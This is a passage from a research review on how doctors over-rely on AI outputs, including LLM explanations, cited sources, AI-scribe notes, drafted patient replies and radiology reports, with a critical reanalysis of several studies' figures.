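The experiment with people did not vary the wording, so to isolate its effect, Cheng and colleagues simulated the readers with another LLM, prompting it either to reason by the rules of probability or to show a list of human biases. When eight LLMs presented the same facts in their own words, the two simulated readers disagreed on about 1% to 3% of questions for the four strongest models and 6% to 16% for the others. But an LLM told to be biased is weak evidence of how doctors respond. The human results show that accurate statements can precede a harmful switch, but not that different wording would have prevented it.

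### Reasons

When an LLM gives reasons for its diagnosis, the radiologist can check each one separately. But an LLM can produce plausible reasons for almost any diagnosis, and the radiologist may count them as evidence when they only restate the diagnosis.

Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that step-by-step text can encourage unwarranted deference. Many LLMs generate intermediate text, known as a chain of thought, before their final answer, which often makes the answer more accurate. Sentences such as "I first considered infection, but the edge suggests cancer" resemble a careful colleague's account. Readers may infer that the system understands the case and knows more than they do, and let its assessment of the evidence replace their own. In a study of paediatric care cited in the paper, some clinicians who saw an explanation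 that contradicted medical facts responded that "the model must know something I don't".

The steps may also differ from the computation that produced the answer, and many products show only a summary of them. Lack and colleagues therefore want training courses to warn users against asking LLMs for their reasons. Their paper presents an argument without new data, and the possible mismatch does not justify so strong a conclusion. The radiologist can disprove "the nodule is new" even if that claim did not influence the recommendation, and he will then want to reconsider the biopsy. The mismatch matters more when he finds nothing wrong, because confirming every stated reason does not confirm an answer the model reached another way.

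*Deciphering Diagnoses* (Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov, 2023) provided early evidence that explanations increase agreement with diagnoses. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 patients' complaints and the diagnoses doctors had recorded, and asked it to explain why the complaints fitted each diagnosis. Three experienced doctors, who did not know where the explanations came from, judged whether 500 diagnoses were reasonable, then later judged nearly all of them again without the explanations.

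All three doctors agreed more often when they had an explanation. One accepted 38 diagnoses only with the explanation and 11 only without it, another 39 and 17, and the third 48 and 7. Acceptance was therefore roughly 5 to 9 percentage points higher with explanations. However, the doctors always saw the versions with explanations first, so they may have accepted fewer diagnoses in the second round because they had become stricter with practice. They may also have remembered some explanations in that round, which would have made the effect look smaller than it was.

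Umerenkov and colleagues cannot say how much of the extra agreement was over-reliance, because they had no independent check on the diagnoses. More worryingly, a team member with medical training reread 40 explanations that at least two doctors had called faulty and counted 24 invented symptoms, where the doctors had reported 12. The doctors could have detected an invented symptom by comparing the explanation with the short list of complaints in front of them.

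### Reasoning against a list of alternatives

A list of alternative diagnoses can remind a doctor of a disease she had not considered. But if the list looks complete, she may not notice what it omits. For example, if an LLM lists five causes of a lung nodule, all requiring treatment, a radiologist may choose among the five instead of asking whether the nodule needs treatment at all.

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups to compare formats of LLM advice. Each radiologist diagnosed the same 20 published cases from a short description and one or two scans, writing their own diagnosis rather than choosing from options. A control group of 24 had no LLM. The other three groups received advice from an early-2024 version of GPT-4, with any errors left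 in. One group saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation, another saw five diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, and the third saw one diagnosis with detailed step-by-step reasoning.

| | Plain answer | Five diagnoses | Step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Radiologists** | 24 | 30 | 23 |
| **GPT-4's first diagnosis correct** | 75% | 65% | 80% |
| **Radiologists' gain over no LLM (95% CI)** | 5.0 points (−1.8 to 11.8) | 2.5 points (−4.0 to 9.0) | 12.2 points (5.3 to 19.2) |
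| **Followed a right diagnosis with a right explanation** | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| **Followed a right diagnosis with a wrong explanation** | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| **Followed a wrong diagnosis with a right explanation** | 25.0% | 63.3% | No such cases |
| **Followed a wrong diagnosis with a wrong explanation** | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning scored 7.2 points higher than those who saw the plain answer and 9.7 points higher than those who saw the list. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the LLM's errors. That is true compared with the list, whose readers followed most wrong diagnoses. But radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning (30.4%) as with the plain answer (25.0% or 30.6%), so the table doesn't show that reasoning helped them catch more errors than the plain answer did.

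The radiologists also do not appear to have used the reasoning to test the diagnosis. They accepted 94.0% of correct diagnoses that came with a wrong explanation and 90.8% of those that came with a correct one. If they had been relying on the reasoning, the wrong explanations should have made them accept fewer. They may have recognised these diagnoses from the scans and paid little attention to the text.

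Part of the advantage of reasoning over the plain answer came from better advice. GPT-4 gave 16 correct diagnoses out of 20 when asked to reason in steps and 15 with the plain prompt. If the two sets of advice differed on only one case, that case could account for at most 5 of the 7.2 points. After adjustment for whether each diagnosis and explanation was right, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with reasoning as with the plain answer. But when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which the LLM's output was right in every format or wrong in every format, reasoning no longer had a significant effect. In those cases the radiologists were right 89.6% of the time with the plain answer, 94.0% with reasoning and 95.8% with the list. The researchers note that this restriction excludes the cases in which the format could matter most.

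The list's poor result is harder to dismiss. The list was slightly longer than the reasoning, at about 209 words compared with 189, so more text alone does not improve judgement. In three of the seven cases where the list's top diagnosis was wrong, the right one was second. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give an impression of completeness and discourage doctors from thinking of others. That would explain why doctors overlooked diagnoses missing from the list, but not why they preferred a wrong first option to a right second one. The ranking may have mattered more.

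The figures for wrong diagnoses come from only four to seven cases in each group, and the formats did not all contain errors on the same cases, so the list's errors may have been easier to believe. Spitzer and colleagues also did not record the radiologists' answers before they saw the LLM's, so some might have made the same mistake without it, as many of Cusacovich's doctors did.

### Cited sources

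A reference lets a clinician check an LLM's claim against a source the LLM did not write. If the LLM cites a guideline in support of a biopsy, Mrs Lind's radiologist may open the guideline and find that its advice is about nodules that have grown. But a clinician may also take the reference as a sign that somebody has already checked the claim. Lack and colleagues cite research in which fewer than 1% of people who saw Google's AI summaries clicked through to a source. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment with non-experts in which citations raised trust in an LLM's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random.

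Some designs make citations quicker to check. UroBot, a urology chatbot described in *Enhancing clinicians' trust in large language models via transparent source attribution* (2026), shows previews of the source text with its references. *PaperTrail* reports a laboratory experiment in which verifiable sources reduced reliance on wrong answers, while explanations tended to increase reliance on both right and wrong answers.

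Chanda and colleagues studied what dermatology doctors do after looking at the sources. Their system, CORA, uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software finds relevant documents and gives them to an LLM along with the question. CORA searches clinical guidelines and a textbook, checks whether the passages are sufficient, and can search up to twice more with a revised query. It then gives the LLM the ten best passages, and the LLM must answer from them and list those it used. Retrieval can make the LLM's answers more accurate as well as easier to check. On recent case reports, it raised the accuracy of the weakest of five models from 37.5% to 60.2%, and that of GPT-5 from 77.1% to 80.5%.

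Forty-six physicians from 21 countries each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After answering alone, they saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, with relevant sentences highlighted. They rated whether each passage contained enough information to support CORA's answer, then kept or changed their own. For these questions, the LLM (Llama-4 Scout) returned only the letter of an option, so a fluent generated argument cannot explain the physicians' mistakes.

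Over 736 decisions, physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers. Thirty-seven physicians improved, eight stayed the same and one got worse. When CORA was right and their first answer was wrong, physicians switched to the right answer in 110 of 171 decisions (RAIR, 64.3%). When CORA was wrong and their first answer was right, they kept their own in 31 of 48 (RSR, 64.6%). Under-reliance therefore led to 61 errors and over-reliance to 17. By these counts, CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time.

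Of their 23 harmful changes, 17 occurred when CORA was wrong and six when CORA's answer matched their correct first answer. They made a harmful change in about 1% of the matching cases, compared with 35% when CORA was wrong, so random changes of mind explain few of the 17.

Chanda and colleagues do not call this overall pattern automation bias. They reason that indiscriminate deference would produce a high RAIR and an RSR near zero, whereas the share of wrong advice that physicians resisted was about equal to the share of right advice they accepted. That argument rules out automation bias as a general habit but not in individual decisions, since a physician can defer blindly on one question and think hard about the next. The 17 abandoned answers count as over-reliance whether or not blind deference caused them. The procedure made blind deference less likely, because physicians had to rate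 every passage before they could revise an answer.

Splitting the decisions by the physician's own ratings gives a less reassuring picture:

| | At least one citation seemed to support CORA | No citation seemed to support CORA |
|---|---|---|
| **Physician first wrong, CORA right: adopted the right answer (RAIR)** | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| **Physician first right, CORA wrong: kept the right answer (RSR)** | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

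When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's answer, they adopted 77% of the correct answers they had initially missed, but also abandoned 65% of their own correct answers. When they saw no such support, they adopted 34% and abandoned 8%. Perceived support was therefore associated more with a general readiness to change answers than with better judgment about when to change them.

The RSR of 92.0% is not enough to show good judgement, because physicians also rejected two-thirds of the right advice. In the 75 disagreements in the right-hand column, they finished with 40 right answers, while copying CORA would have given them 50. CORA's unsupported answers were weaker evidence than its supported ones, but when exactly one of CORA and the physician was right, it was still more likely to be CORA.

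Trusting a supported answer was also reasonable on average. CORA was right on 92.9% of the questions where most raters found a supportive citation, compared with 65.8% of the others. But the counts imply that physicians also found at least one supportive citation in 46 of the 92 decisions in which CORA was wrong. A passage can describe the right disease and the right drug without establishing that the patient should receive it. Chanda and colleagues call this mismatch between apparent and real support "grounding miscalibration."

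### Why perceived support may not be the cause

According to the abstract, citations "created" this asymmetry, but the experiment did not randomise how supportive they were. Physicians judged that themselves, after seeing CORA's answer. Suppose a physician chose eczema but had doubts, and CORA answered psoriasis. Her doubts may lead her both to read a vague passage about psoriasis as supportive and to change her answer. The citation would then appear to have persuaded her, although she might have switched without it.

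Differences in question difficulty could produce the same pattern. On a difficult question, the wrong option may closely resemble the right one, so textbook passages seem to fit both and physicians are less sure of their first answer. On an easier question, a physician who knows that CORA is wrong will probably reject both its answer and its citations. Perceived support would then predict physicians' decisions even if it did not influence them.

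Chance is less likely to explain the whole difference. The 95% confidence interval for RSR ran from 17.2% to 52.6% with perceived support and from 79.2% to 100% without it. But the size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only 48 decisions, and Chanda and colleagues describe the estimates as imprecise and observational in their limitations.

The CORA study had no group that saw CORA's answer without sources, so it cannot show whether a wrong answer with citations misled more physicians than the same answer would have without them. The researchers propose an experiment to test causation. It would pair right and wrong recommendations with passages that support them, contradict them or merely match the topic, and would also include recommendations without citations.

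Citations could influence doctors more or less in practice than they did in the study. Physicians in the study had to read the passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted, whereas a busy doctor may only notice that references exist. The researchers also hid the names of the guidelines and textbook, removing any authority a famous name might add. They used only questions for which CORA classified its retrieved material as sufficient, fewer than half of the original set. On the remaining questions, weak citations might have been more common, or easier to recognise as weak.

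### Why the experiments seem to disagree

Umerenkov and colleagues (2023) found that explanations made doctors more likely to agree with the AI, while Spitzer and colleagues (2026) concluded that seeing the AI's reasoning helped doctors correct errors. These results conflict less than they appear to because the studies measured different things. More agreement is an improvement when the AI's diagnosis is right, but Umerenkov's experiment could not measure whether doctors rejected wrong diagnoses. Spitzer's radiologists followed right diagnoses at least as often with reasoning as with a plain answer, but they rejected wrong ones no more often.

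The prompts differed too. Umerenkov's team gave GPT-3.5 a finished diagnosis and asked why it was correct. That prompt invites a one-sided answer, because the model can cite true facts that support the diagnosis and leave out the rest. Spitzer's team asked GPT-4 to reason its way to a diagnosis. In that format, every wrong diagnosis came with a faulty explanation, so an attentive reader had a flaw to find.

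Readers also differed in what they could check and how well. The radiologists had the scans in front of them and worked in their own specialty. The doctors in the 2023 experiment had only a line or two about the patient's complaints, and Cheng's participants, whose medical training nobody verified, were wrong on most questions before they read anything. Lack and colleagues cite a dermatology experiment in which AI explanations produced more automation bias in lay people than in experienced physicians. But expertise and access to the image do not always prevent automation bias. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment could see the X-rays and the flawed image explanations, and still followed the biased model.

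Timing may explain why Cheng's participants changed so few answers in either direction. They answered before reading the analysis, whereas Spitzer's radiologists did not have to record an answer first. Spitzer and colleagues cite an earlier trial in which diagnostic suggestions improved GPs' accuracy if they came before the GP had formed a hypothesis, but made little difference afterwards. Chanda's physicians also answered first, yet when they were wrong and the AI was right, they adopted its answer 64% of the time, compared with 36% for Cheng's participants. Chanda's physicians had source passages to read, but the two groups also differed in expertise and in the questions they answered, so the comparison cannot show that the sources caused the gap.

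## Errors left in AI-drafted messages, notes and reports

A doctor who opens an AI-drafted note or reply usually hasn't decided what it should say, unlike the dermatology physicians in Chanda's study, who chose an answer before they saw the AI's. She reads a finished text and decides whether to change it. She has to notice both false statements and omissions, such as Mrs Lind's liver lesion, for which the draft contains no sentence to question.

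### From conversation to signature

Ambient scribes record a consultation and draft the clinical note. With older dictation software, the doctor spoke the note into a microphone, as *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* explains. An ambient scribe instead has to transcribe the conversation, work out who was speaking and reduce it all to what matters. *For the record*, a review of the technology, points out that deciding what to leave out requires judgement.

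Suppose Mrs Lind mentions to her GP that another hospital scanned her chest three years ago. That remark could disappear at any of several steps:

| Step | How the remark could disappear | What could bring it back |
|---|---|---|
| **Conversation** | An interpreter leaves it out | Asking Mrs Lind again |
| **Transcription** | The microphone misses it | The recording, if anyone kept it |
| **Drafting** | The LLM treats it as small talk | The transcript |
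| **Review** | The GP reads a fluent note and does not notice the gap | The GP's memory |
| **After signature** | Other doctors assume the note is complete | The older scan, if someone finds it |

Even a careful reviewer can miss an error made before the AI drafts the note. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* tested two AI scribes on simulated consultations containing 20 interpreter errors. One scribe carried 11 of them into its notes and the other carried 12. They repeated eight and ten of the ten errors in interpreting the patient's words, but only three and two of the ten in interpreting the clinician's, presumably because the scribes had also recorded what the clinician originally said. In one example, the interpreter left out a patient's remark about not hearing well, and a doctor who didn't speak the patient's language might not notice the omission even after checking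 every line of the note.

In *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) had people read 11 scripts from real consultations aloud to two commercial AI scribes. The 44 draft notes contained 127 errors, 88 of them omissions. The researchers argue that omissions may be the hardest errors to spot because the doctor has to recall the conversation to notice them, whereas she only has to recognise a false statement. Recall gets harder if she reviews her notes after seeing several more patients.

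Other audits disagree about how common omissions are. In *One note in three* (2026), which covers 565 notes from three scribes, omissions make up 23.1% of errors, compared with 54% to 86% in earlier audits. Much of the gap could come from how auditors count, because recording more errors of other kinds lowers the share of omissions even when just as many notes have something missing. The 2026 audit found omissions in 15.4% of notes, close to the 18% in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, where physicians who used a scribe rated its drafts. Those physicians could report only the omissions they noticed. In the 2026 audit, two AI models tried to refute each suspected error, and they may have dismissed omissions whose importance was debatable. Between 28% and 97% of the notes in that audit contained a verified failure, depending on the standard applied.

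### Flawed replies to patients

Many health systems let patients message their doctors through an online portal, and some now use an LLM to draft the replies. In 2025, *npj Digital Medicine* published a simulation of this process by researchers including Joshua Biro and Raj Ratwani of MedStar Health, a US hospital system. In *Research Explores the Value of Rapid Testing of AI in Healthcare*, Biro and Ratwani write that 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafted replies, four of which contained errors. The physicians came from 13 clinical sites, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*.

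One draft misspelled the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to convey the urgency of a possible blood clot. The fourth treated a child's symptoms as a stomach bug when they pointed to diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes. Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent the flawed drafts unedited, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction. Five physicians caught the ketoacidosis, and only one caught all four errors.

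Together, these figures imply that between four and eight physicians edited each flawed draft but left the error in. Since they changed the text, sending drafts unread does not fully explain why they missed the errors.

The physicians caught the omissions about as rarely as the false statements, which does not fit the idea that omissions are harder to spot. But four errors are too few to settle the question. These omissions also did not test memory as omissions in a scribe's note do, because the physician could read the patient's message and had to realise what it meant.

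The physicians missed two-thirds of the errors on average. But all 20 worked from AI drafts, and without them some might still have missed the ketoacidosis or given outdated vaccine advice.

The researchers suggest that physicians became less vigilant because most of the drafts were sound. Afterwards, 90% of the physicians agreed that the drafts were trustworthy and 75% that they were safe to use. These ratings fit the explanation, but testing it would require giving some physicians a higher proportion of flawed drafts.

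### Editing compared with writing

*Editing with AI* (Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues, 2025) compared answers that doctors wrote themselves with answers based on AI drafts. Nine ophthalmologists at an Indian eye hospital answered 144 common patient questions about cataract surgery. For each question, one doctor wrote an answer from scratch, another edited a GPT-4o draft, and a third typed instructions telling the LLM how to revise its draft.

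| | Writing from scratch | Editing the draft | Instructing the LLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Drafts changed** | None supplied | 34 of 144 (23.6%) | 51 of 144 (35.4%) |
| **Average time per answer** | 52.0 seconds | 27.9 seconds | 46.4 seconds |
| **Average length** | 90 characters | 335 characters | 352 characters |
| **Harmful ratings** | 14 | 7 | 5 |

Other doctors in the study, who weren't told how their colleagues had produced the answers, judged both kinds of AI-assisted answer more accurate, more complete and less likely to cause harm. The drafts therefore seem to have helped overall, but some of the advantage may come from comparing full paragraphs with very short replies. The difference in length may also have let the raters guess which answers came from the LLM.

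The doctors caught some serious mistakes. One draft told patients that no needle goes into the eye during cataract surgery, and two doctors corrected or removed the claim. But they left smaller disagreements uncorrected. One draft said that patients could wash their hair after a week. A surgeon who would have told them to wait two weeks kept the advice because it was "not completely wrong". He had noticed the disagreement, but the draft had changed what he thought was worth correcting.

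A count of factual errors would miss this case because one week may be defensible, but the patient still received the LLM's advice under the surgeon's name. Another doctor in the study welcomed the uniformity that unedited drafts can bring, since a hospital may not want each surgeon to give a different date for the same follow-up visit. Leaving the draft alone may improve care if it follows the hospital's guideline, but if the figure came from somewhere else, every surgeon who leaves it in spreads the same unsupported advice.

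### What survives in signed notes

Researchers know much more about errors in AI scribes' drafts than about those that remain after clinicians sign them. For comparison, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software* (2018) counted errors from older dictation software at three stages. The software's drafts of 75 discharge summaries contained 3,892 errors. Professional transcriptionists reduced these to 195, and 163 remained after doctors signed the summaries. Most of the remaining errors were slips in ordinary English, but 49 were in clinical information, down only from 62 in the transcriptionists' version.

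The doctors did better with 83 office notes, where the number of errors fell from 128 to 53 at the same stage. These are net changes, since a doctor can introduce one error while removing another. The transcriptionists had already corrected most of the mistakes. Still, these doctors had dictated the text and knew what they had meant to say. Checking a scribe's note is probably harder because the doctor didn't compose it.

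Research on AI-written summaries mostly measures errors in the drafts. *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* tested GPT-4 on 100 emergency visits and found that 47% of the summaries omitted relevant information and 42% contained hallucinations. The potential for harm was low, averaging 0.57 on a scale up to 7. The study did not measure how many of these errors doctors would miss.

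Surveys of scribe users miss some errors because doctors cannot report the ones they overlooked. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey that included 141 British GPs who used scribes, 44% said they found errors in 10% to 30% of the documentation. Forty-one percent corrected nearly all of the documentation, and 16% corrected a tenth or less. GPs who corrected so little might have had an excellent scribe or might have been reading carelessly.

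Comparing drafts with signed notes at least shows where doctors edit most. *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* reports that doctors edit most of these notes before signing and focus on the assessment and plan, which give the diagnosis and next steps. Mrs Lind's remark about the old scan belongs in the history, which doctors edit less. Her GP could therefore revise the plan carefully while relying on a history that lacks the fact most likely to change it.

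Doctors also change how certain the text sounds. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) found that when doctors replaced part of an AI scribe's draft, they added words such as "possibly" more often than they removed them. This suggests that they do not simply accept the draft's confidence. But the analysis covered only passages that doctors rewrote, so it cannot show whether they left unwarranted confidence elsewhere. In Sharma's experiment, one surgeon complained that the LLM was too cautious for patients who wanted a clear answer.

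### Drafted radiology reports

A radiologist who edits a draft can check it against the scan, which is still on the screen. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested this with three readers, a qualified radiologist and two trainees, and 20 chest CT scans. The researchers had GPT-4 prepare drafts from the original reports, then add one to three errors to half of them, including invented and missing findings. For comparison, the readers also completed reports from a standard template describing a normal scan.

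An independent radiologist found an average of 0.27 clinically significant errors per report in the 30 that began as AI drafts and 0.38 in the 29 that began as templates. These averages amount to about eight and eleven errors in total, a difference that chance could easily produce. The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with templates to 435 with AI drafts.

The eight errors include any that the readers made themselves. If the flawed drafts were spread evenly, the readers received about 15 of them, containing at least 15 planted errors. The readers therefore seem to have removed many of the planted errors, unlike the physicians in the message simulation, although the reviewer counted only clinically significant errors. The readers had several minutes with each scan, and the software highlighted every abnormal finding in the draft, true or false. The highlighting would help a reader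 catch an invented nodule but not a missing one.

The average also mixes sound drafts with flawed ones. The researchers found no significant difference when they analysed flawed drafts separately, but the sample was too small to rule out real harm. Four of the seven authors worked part-time for a radiology AI company.

The template is not quite an unaided baseline either. It includes "no consolidation or mass" by default, so a tired radiologist can sign a false sentence without any AI. The experiment therefore compares two kinds of ready-made text. This is the relevant comparison for hospitals that already use templates, but it cannot show how either kind compares with writing a report from scratch.

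Real drafting systems may make mistakes that are harder to spot than planted ones. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study of chest X-rays in which reviewers judged that 18.5% of AI reports and 17.8% of radiologists' reports missed a finding. A radiologist who reads the whole image before opening the draft could catch many of the AI's omissions if she and the AI miss different things, but if they tend to miss the same faint lesions, the draft will only confirm the mistake she would have made without it.

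### What edit rates and review times can show

Hospitals can easily count how many AI drafts their doctors change, but they can learn little about over-reliance from that count unless they also know which drafts were wrong. Suppose two doctors each review 100 drafts, 20 of which contain an error. One corrects 15 of the flawed drafts and rewords 15 sound ones. The other rewords 30 sound drafts and leaves all the flawed ones unchanged. Both have an edit rate of 30%, but the first signs five flawed drafts and the second signs 20. If all 100 drafts had been correct, a doctor could have changed none of them without showing any bias.

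Edits also reflect taste. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) found that doctors mostly deleted, combined and reworded text, and that how heavily they edited varied between individuals by more than specialty could explain. Scores that compare the wording of the draft and the final note also fail to separate matters of taste from corrections. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that these scores summarise the whole note without showing what changed. Restoring a missing "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence but barely change its similarity score.

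*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* offers a more informative measure, because it compares the draft with a reply that a clinician wrote. *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (2026) matches the content of the two and combines two proportions:

P = matching content ÷ everything in the draft

R = matching content ÷ everything in the clinician's reply

Edit-F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If a draft contains ten points, a clinician's own reply contains 14, and seven match, then precision is 70%, recall is 50% and the edit-F1 is 58%. To turn the draft into that reply, a clinician would have to delete three points and add seven. If doctors who receive the draft delete one point and add none, the gap could indicate over-reliance, although some may reasonably decide that the draft is good enough. The paper uses edit-F1 to evaluate drafts and doesn't propose this test of clinicians.

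Doctors can also avoid a draft's errors by discarding it. In *Poetic or Prosaic?*, they used 11% of the drafted replies they were shown (2,264 of 21,073), and use fell over time. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages*, Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) used an LLM to look for errors in 1,570 drafts at Stanford Health Care. They found 0.27 errors per draft in the 132 that clinicians used, compared with 0.69 in the 1,438 they discarded.

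Obvious faults, such as another patient's details, were rarer in the drafts that clinicians used. Some subtler errors were slightly more common, including failures to send a patient for urgent care or to explain when to seek help. Chen and colleagues had expected this pattern, but the used drafts contained only 36 errors, so these increases may reflect only one or two cases. The LLM's error labels exactly matched a physician's in only half of 100 test messages. Chen and colleagues examined the drafts rather than the replies that clinicians sent, so they could not tell whether clinicians had corrected the errors before sending.

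Review times are similarly ambiguous. In Sharma's experiment, drafts that doctors changed took an average of 50.2 seconds, almost as long as writing from scratch. The time saved came from drafts they left unchanged, which by calculation took about 21 seconds each. That is probably enough time to read about 60 words, but it leaves little to consider what might be missing. If the draft was correct, the doctor saved half a minute without harming the patient, but the log would show the same 21 seconds if she had overlooked an error.

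A longer review time doesn't prove that a clinician checked the draft carefully. A doctor may spend a minute shortening a polite paragraph without verifying the medical advice. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports a saving of about 20 seconds per message and notes that the mental effort of reviewing drafts may offset it. To interpret review times or edits, researchers need some drafts with known errors and some without, ideally mixed into ordinary work with a safeguard that stops flawed replies from reaching patients.

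### Missing sentences and unmarked lesions

Among narrow models, the closest equivalent to a scribe's omission is an image-detection tool's failure to mark a lesion. In both cases, the clinician may assume there was nothing to report. But the radiologist can still find the lesion by searching the scan as she would without the tool. If a scribe omits Mrs Lind's remark, the GP can recover it only from memory or by replaying the recording.

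An AI-drafted radiology report can turn an omission into a false statement. If the AI overlooks a liver lesion and the draft started from a normal template, the report may say "upper abdomen unremarkable". Unlike a detection tool, the draft gives the radiologist a specific claim to check against the scan, but it also supplies a finished description of the liver that the radiologist can sign.

None of these studies measured both kinds of omission in the same clinicians. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested false marks where there was no aneurysm, but not real aneurysms left unmarked. Goldsmith-Pinkham's hospital records showed that radiologists usually agreed with a classifier's negative results, but not how often those results were wrong. Acosta's drafts omitted some findings and invented others, but the published averages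 combine the two kinds of error.

A direct test would have radiologists read scans with a known lesion under three conditions: without AI, with a tool that leaves the lesion unmarked, and with a draft report that omits it. For AI scribes, the baseline would have to be notes that doctors write themselves, which also omit information. *AI scribe tools inferior to human clinician notes* reports such a comparison using unedited drafts. Eleven AI scribes and 18 clinicians wrote notes from recordings of five standardised visits, and raters who did not know the source of each note scored the clinicians' notes higher in every case, including for thoroughness. The next step would be to let doctors edit the AI drafts and measure how much of the missing information they restore.

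## Whether generative outputs produce more over-reliance than classifiers

A fair comparison would give clinicians the same diagnosis, right or wrong, and vary only whether generated text accompanied it. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) came closest in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. They showed 623 lay people and 153 primary care physicians photographs of skin with a classifier's prediction, and randomly varied what accompanied the prediction. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026.

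### One prediction in four formats

One group saw only the predicted diagnosis and the classifier's confidence in it. Each of the other groups also saw a heat map of the image areas that influenced the prediction, three similar images, or a few lines of explanation written by GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

Lay participants judged whether each of 12 moles was a melanoma or harmless, and the classifier was wrong about two. The physicians had the harder task of typing up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 skin conditions, and the classifier was wrong about two or three. About half of each sample answered alone before seeing the AI's answer, which provides an unaided baseline.

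The table gives changes in accuracy in percentage points. Xu and colleagues published the physicians' accuracy by format and by whether the AI was correct only in charts, so the last two columns give adjusted differences from the group that saw the prediction alone.

| | Lay people, AI right | Lay people, AI wrong | Physicians, all images | Physicians, AI right (vs prediction alone) | Physicians, AI wrong (vs prediction alone) |
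|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Prediction alone** | +8.6 | −14.6 | +25.8 | Reference | Reference |
| **Heat map** | +9.5 | −15.3 | +21.6 | −3.5 | +4.4 |
| **Similar images** | +10.9 | −17.0 | +21.0 | −4.8 | +3.9 |
| **LLM text** | +13.4 | −21.1 | +17.7 | −10.0 | +2.8 |

The text increased the classifier's influence on lay people, whether its answer was right or wrong. For wrong predictions alone, the extra loss with text was 6.2 points after adjustment (95% CI −1.3 to 13.7), which could be due to chance. But the gap between the gain from a right prediction and the loss from a wrong one was 11.3 points wider with text than without it (95% CI 1.0 to 21.6).

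The text still helped lay people overall, because the classifier was right about ten of the 12 moles. Compared with the bare prediction, the text added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects stayed constant, the text would do more harm than good once the classifier was wrong more than about 42% of the time (4.8 ÷ 11.3).

The LLM text could persuade people even when it was poor. Three dermatologists rated the explanations. When the prediction was right but the explanation was weak, lay people gained about 9 points more from LLM text than from similar images, and about 11 more than from heat maps. When the prediction was wrong, text that the dermatologists had rated highly lowered performance by 12 points more than a highly rated heat map did. Xu and colleagues made many such comparisons, so any one of these differences could be due to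 chance.

In one of their examples, the classifier mistook an irregular but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the text pointed out that its two halves did not match, which is a recognised warning sign. The researchers suggest that such a sentence can change how a reader sees an ambiguous image, which would be interpretive bias. They could not test this because they did not ask participants to describe the moles.

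Some experiments outside medicine have produced similar results. In Benk and Miller's study, explanations further lowered lay participants' decision thresholds. *PaperTrail* describes an experiment in which explanations raised reliance. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, however, explanations made almost no difference to how often people overrode wrong advice.

### Why the physicians looked resilient

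The physicians gained most from the prediction alone and least from the LLM text. Wrong predictions changed their accuracy by only about two points in any format, which Xu and colleagues interpret as resistance to the AI's errors. In Zewe's MIT news article, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author explains that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI's answer against their training, so they catch a bad explanation.

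In this experiment, though, the diagnosis they had in mind was usually wrong, since physicians working alone put the correct diagnosis first only 11.5% of the time. If they did equally well on the images that the classifier got wrong, abandoning every correct answer would have lowered their accuracy on those images by 11.5 points. The lay people started at 69.7%, so their accuracy could have fallen about six times as far.

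Wrong predictions could have overturned very few correct answers. If the researchers divided the physicians evenly among the conditions, about 19 in each format answered alone first. Those 19 would have seen around 48 wrong predictions in total, and their initial answers would have been right in five or six of those cases. That is too few to show whether physicians resist wrong advice, let alone whether the format affects how well they resist it.

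Accuracy also misses a common form of over-reliance. Suppose a rash is eczema, a physician thinks it is psoriasis, and the classifier calls it Lyme disease. If she switches to Lyme disease, she has followed bad advice, but her score stays at zero because both diagnoses are wrong. Xu and colleagues could have detected this by counting how often physicians adopted the classifier's wrong diagnosis, but they analysed only whether the answers were correct.

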